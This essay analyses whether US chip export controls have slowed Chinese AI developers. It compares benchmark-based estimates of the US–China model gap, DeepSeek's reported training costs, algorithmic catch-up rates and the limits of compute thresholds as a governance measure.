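Nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built without controls, so researchers usually compare the capability gap before and after a rule takes effect. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. But the scores begin in January 2023, three months after the first general limits on AI chips, so they can't be used to measure the gap before those limits.

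The rules also changed too often to treat as a single policy. Chips last for years, so a company training a model in 2025 might still have been using H800s that it bought legally in 2023. Because some chips are smuggled or rented, researchers also can't tell how much compute a restricted developer lacked.

A gap can also widen because the leaders speed up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

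Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could make the measured gap overstate or understate the effect of the controls. A developer that distills an American model can't catch up with it until some time after its release, however many chips the developer has. But distillation also brings a developer with few chips closer to the frontier than it could have come alone.

A rule that affects some developers more than others would allow a better test. The remote-access rule of November 2026 might be one, because a company that trained mainly on rented chips in Malaysia has more to lose than one with its own data centres in China. If companies that relied on rented chips fall behind those with their own data centres over the next two years, a chip shortage would be a likely reason. Researchers would need data on enough companies that one failed training run couldn't decide the result.

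### How far behind Chinese models are

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The data end around December 2025.

The most detailed overall measure from 2026 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. In April, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance on a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek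 V4 Pro is about eight months behind the frontier.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI also found almost no gap in mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% on all three tests. But it found a wide gap on a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them for their results. It also included some private benchmarks, which developers have little chance to train on. But it gave all five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would change the estimated lag. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results show the gap between the US and China widening, while an index from the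 research firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

The gap between US and Chinese models looks much smaller in percentages than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the difference between the top models at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. If these are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes, a larger difference than 3%. Closing the last 3% on a test that leading models have nearly mastered may also take longer than closing 15% on a newer test.

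The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and "all but erased" the American lead. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness, in which case it need not reflect a lack of chips.

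In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports more precise cyber results for two other models, both Chinese. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) matched the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute concludes that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

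That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the simulated attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the leading cyber model even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on that test must be longer than seven months. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

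In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a separate cyber index.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and closed models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
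| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models | Published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model, LiveBench | September 2026 | 3% |

Assuming Chinese developers would not have overtaken American ones without the controls, the controls account for at most the whole gap between them, which is about eight months on these measures. The controls account for less if Chinese developers would have trailed anyway, as Mistral does.

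### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, people can easily mistake this for the gap between China and the United States.

The two groups don't match exactly, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American but open-weight. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141, two days before GPT-5, which scores 150. That nine-point gap is slightly larger than the average eight-point gap between open and closed models in 2026, even though the same company made both models with access to the same chips. Part of the open-closed gap therefore comes from what companies decide to publish.

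Epoch AI used different rules for the two comparisons, so they don't show that China's lag shrank from seven months to four. In the open-closed comparison, an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. And at 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise by eight points.

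The true gap may be larger still. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate gives about the lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though this could be a coincidence. The LessWrong analysis also mentions that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may not run open-weight models as well as their developers do. CAISI checked for such problems by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

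### What Chinese developers say about chips

In a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI put enormous compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models.

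Z.ai delayed releases in its GLM series after losing access to chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the technology journalist Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

These people know what their teams had to give up, which no benchmark can measure. They also have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses a weak result and supports a request for government help. DeepSeek's V3.2 report is the most convincing of these statements, because it admits a specific weakness while otherwise promoting the model. Still, a developer can be short of chips for reasons other than export controls, such as the shortage at TSMC.

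### DeepSeek's training cost

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. When R1 became famous in January 2025, many people quoted that figure as R1's training cost and took it as proof that the controls had failed.

The number of hours is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which works out to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That is a third of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large training run.

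But the $5.6 million covers only the training of the final model. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the additional training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of serving users. The training took 2,048 H800s about 57 days. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, buying that many would have cost $77 million. A developer without a cluster of this size could not have repeated the training for $5.6 million unless someone was willing to rent it one.

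*The LLM Mirage* cites DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as state-of-the-art models that Chinese companies trained on chips permitted under the export rules. This is weaker evidence against controls than it seems, because one of those chips, the H800, calculated about as fast as an H100. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 rule left a large gap, but we can infer much less from it about what the company could have done if the rule had cut its compute by 90%.

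### How quickly better algorithms make up for less compute

Suppose that a certain capability takes C operations to train today, and that better algorithms divide this requirement by g every year. After t years it has fallen to C/gᵗ. A developer with only a tenth of the original compute can reach the same capability once C/gᵗ = C/10, which happens after

t = log(10) / log(g)

years. The answer depends heavily on g:

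| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Extra time with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years |

The lowest value comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using models from 2012 to 2023, they estimate that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or g from 5.3 down to 1.8, so a g of 6 is slightly above the interval. The highest value, 60, comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives a range of 16 to 60. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on broader tests, so his estimate includes improvements from the later stages of training. It may also include some gains from distillation.

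In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V2 matched the original GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, using about 1/21 of GPT-4's estimated training compute. This implies a g of about 14, which means a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about ten extra months to catch up. But a single pair of models is a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 110 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used for V3, yet the two models, released around the same time, scored within a point of each other.

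The formula gives the time needed to reach a fixed capability, but the leaders will have moved on by then. Finding the distance to the frontier also requires knowing how fast everyone's compute is growing. Suppose g is 3 and the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year, so that the two together improve the leaders' position twelvefold a year. A developer whose compute is always a tenth of theirs stays log(10)/log(12) ≈ 0.9 years behind. If that developer's compute doesn't grow at all, the lag increases by nearly seven months every year. Controls that stop a rival's compute from growing should therefore matter much more in the long run than a one-time cut to it.

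### Evidence that controls slow developers down

DeepSeek's compute seems to have grown slowly. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2, released in December 2025, took only 27% more compute than training V3 a year earlier. The American company xAI increased its training compute about 17-fold in the 11 months between Grok-2 and Grok 4, although the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Part of the difference was a choice, because DeepSeek built V3.2 on top of V3 instead of starting again, but a company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to do that.

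Less compute also means fewer experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released models. A developer with a tenth of the compute would have to run fewer or smaller experiments and would probably discover improvements more slowly. The delay formula leaves out this effect because it uses the same rate of algorithmic improvement for every developer. That is reasonable for published methods, but not for those that companies keep secret.

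Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s, so its results would have been the same if DeepSeek had owned no chips. Low prices aren't good evidence of ample capacity either. The UK AI Security Institute calculates that a long run of its simulated attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model may be cheap to run, and a company can charge little per request while limiting how many requests it accepts.

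### Evidence that controls fail or backfire

DeepSeek's progress is also the best evidence for the opposite view. Between V3 and V3.2, its ECI score rose by 13 points, about as fast as the frontier moved, with only 27% more training compute. Over that year, better methods made up for nearly all the compute that DeepSeek didn't add. But DeepSeek also went from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model, a switch that a developer can make only once. To keep up the pace without more compute, it would need to find other improvements as large.

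Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Mint, attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to the hardware available there. He thinks this could weaken the effect of the chip restrictions. If so, the controls may push Chinese companies to develop software for Huawei's chips that they would never have written while they could buy Nvidia's, and they would still benefit from it if Washington later lifted the controls.

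Chip controls don't stop investors from funding Chinese developers. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025. CAISI (2026) judged that the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and reported that Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Money from investors can pay for engineers, Chinese chips and, where the rules allow, rented chips.

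*The LLM Mirage* argues that compute restrictions burden the wrong people. Country tiers and compute thresholds sort developers by their alliances and their place in the supply chain, not by whether they have built anything dangerous. A large company can afford the reporting, secure buildings and outside evaluations that such rules require, while a small laboratory or public-interest group often can't. The paper doesn't measure how many small developers have given up on projects because of these costs, but it is plausible that some have. Many of the H200 approvals went to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which were also the companies best able to rent chips abroad.

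### Compute as a measure of risk

Even if controls hold back Chinese language models, they may do little to achieve their official purpose of slowing China's military modernisation. *The LLM Mirage* points out that Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither requires a large cluster, so comparing chatbots can't show whether the controls have slowed this kind of work.

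Sara Hooker criticises the use of training compute as a legal threshold in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a model trained with more compute isn't always riskier. Thresholds also ignore what people do with a model after it is trained.

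Epoch AI's estimates support the first point. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and scores 126 on the ECI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, and scores 148. The EU therefore presumes that GPT-4 poses a systemic risk but doesn't presume this of Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model, although the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

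Regulators could keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would fall to about 4 × 10²³ after three years. That would cover even gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's smallest recent models, and bring in many small developers. Ansari accepts that thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

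Second, more computation at inference may make up for less in training. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer, as with a program that either works or doesn't. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which heavy use of inference lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one places any obligation on inference.

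Companies seldom publish how much of their compute goes to inference, so the extent of the shift toward it is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that inference made up less than a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If that share is growing, training thresholds will miss more of what makes models capable, but chip restrictions could become more important because every extra attempt at a problem requires chips.
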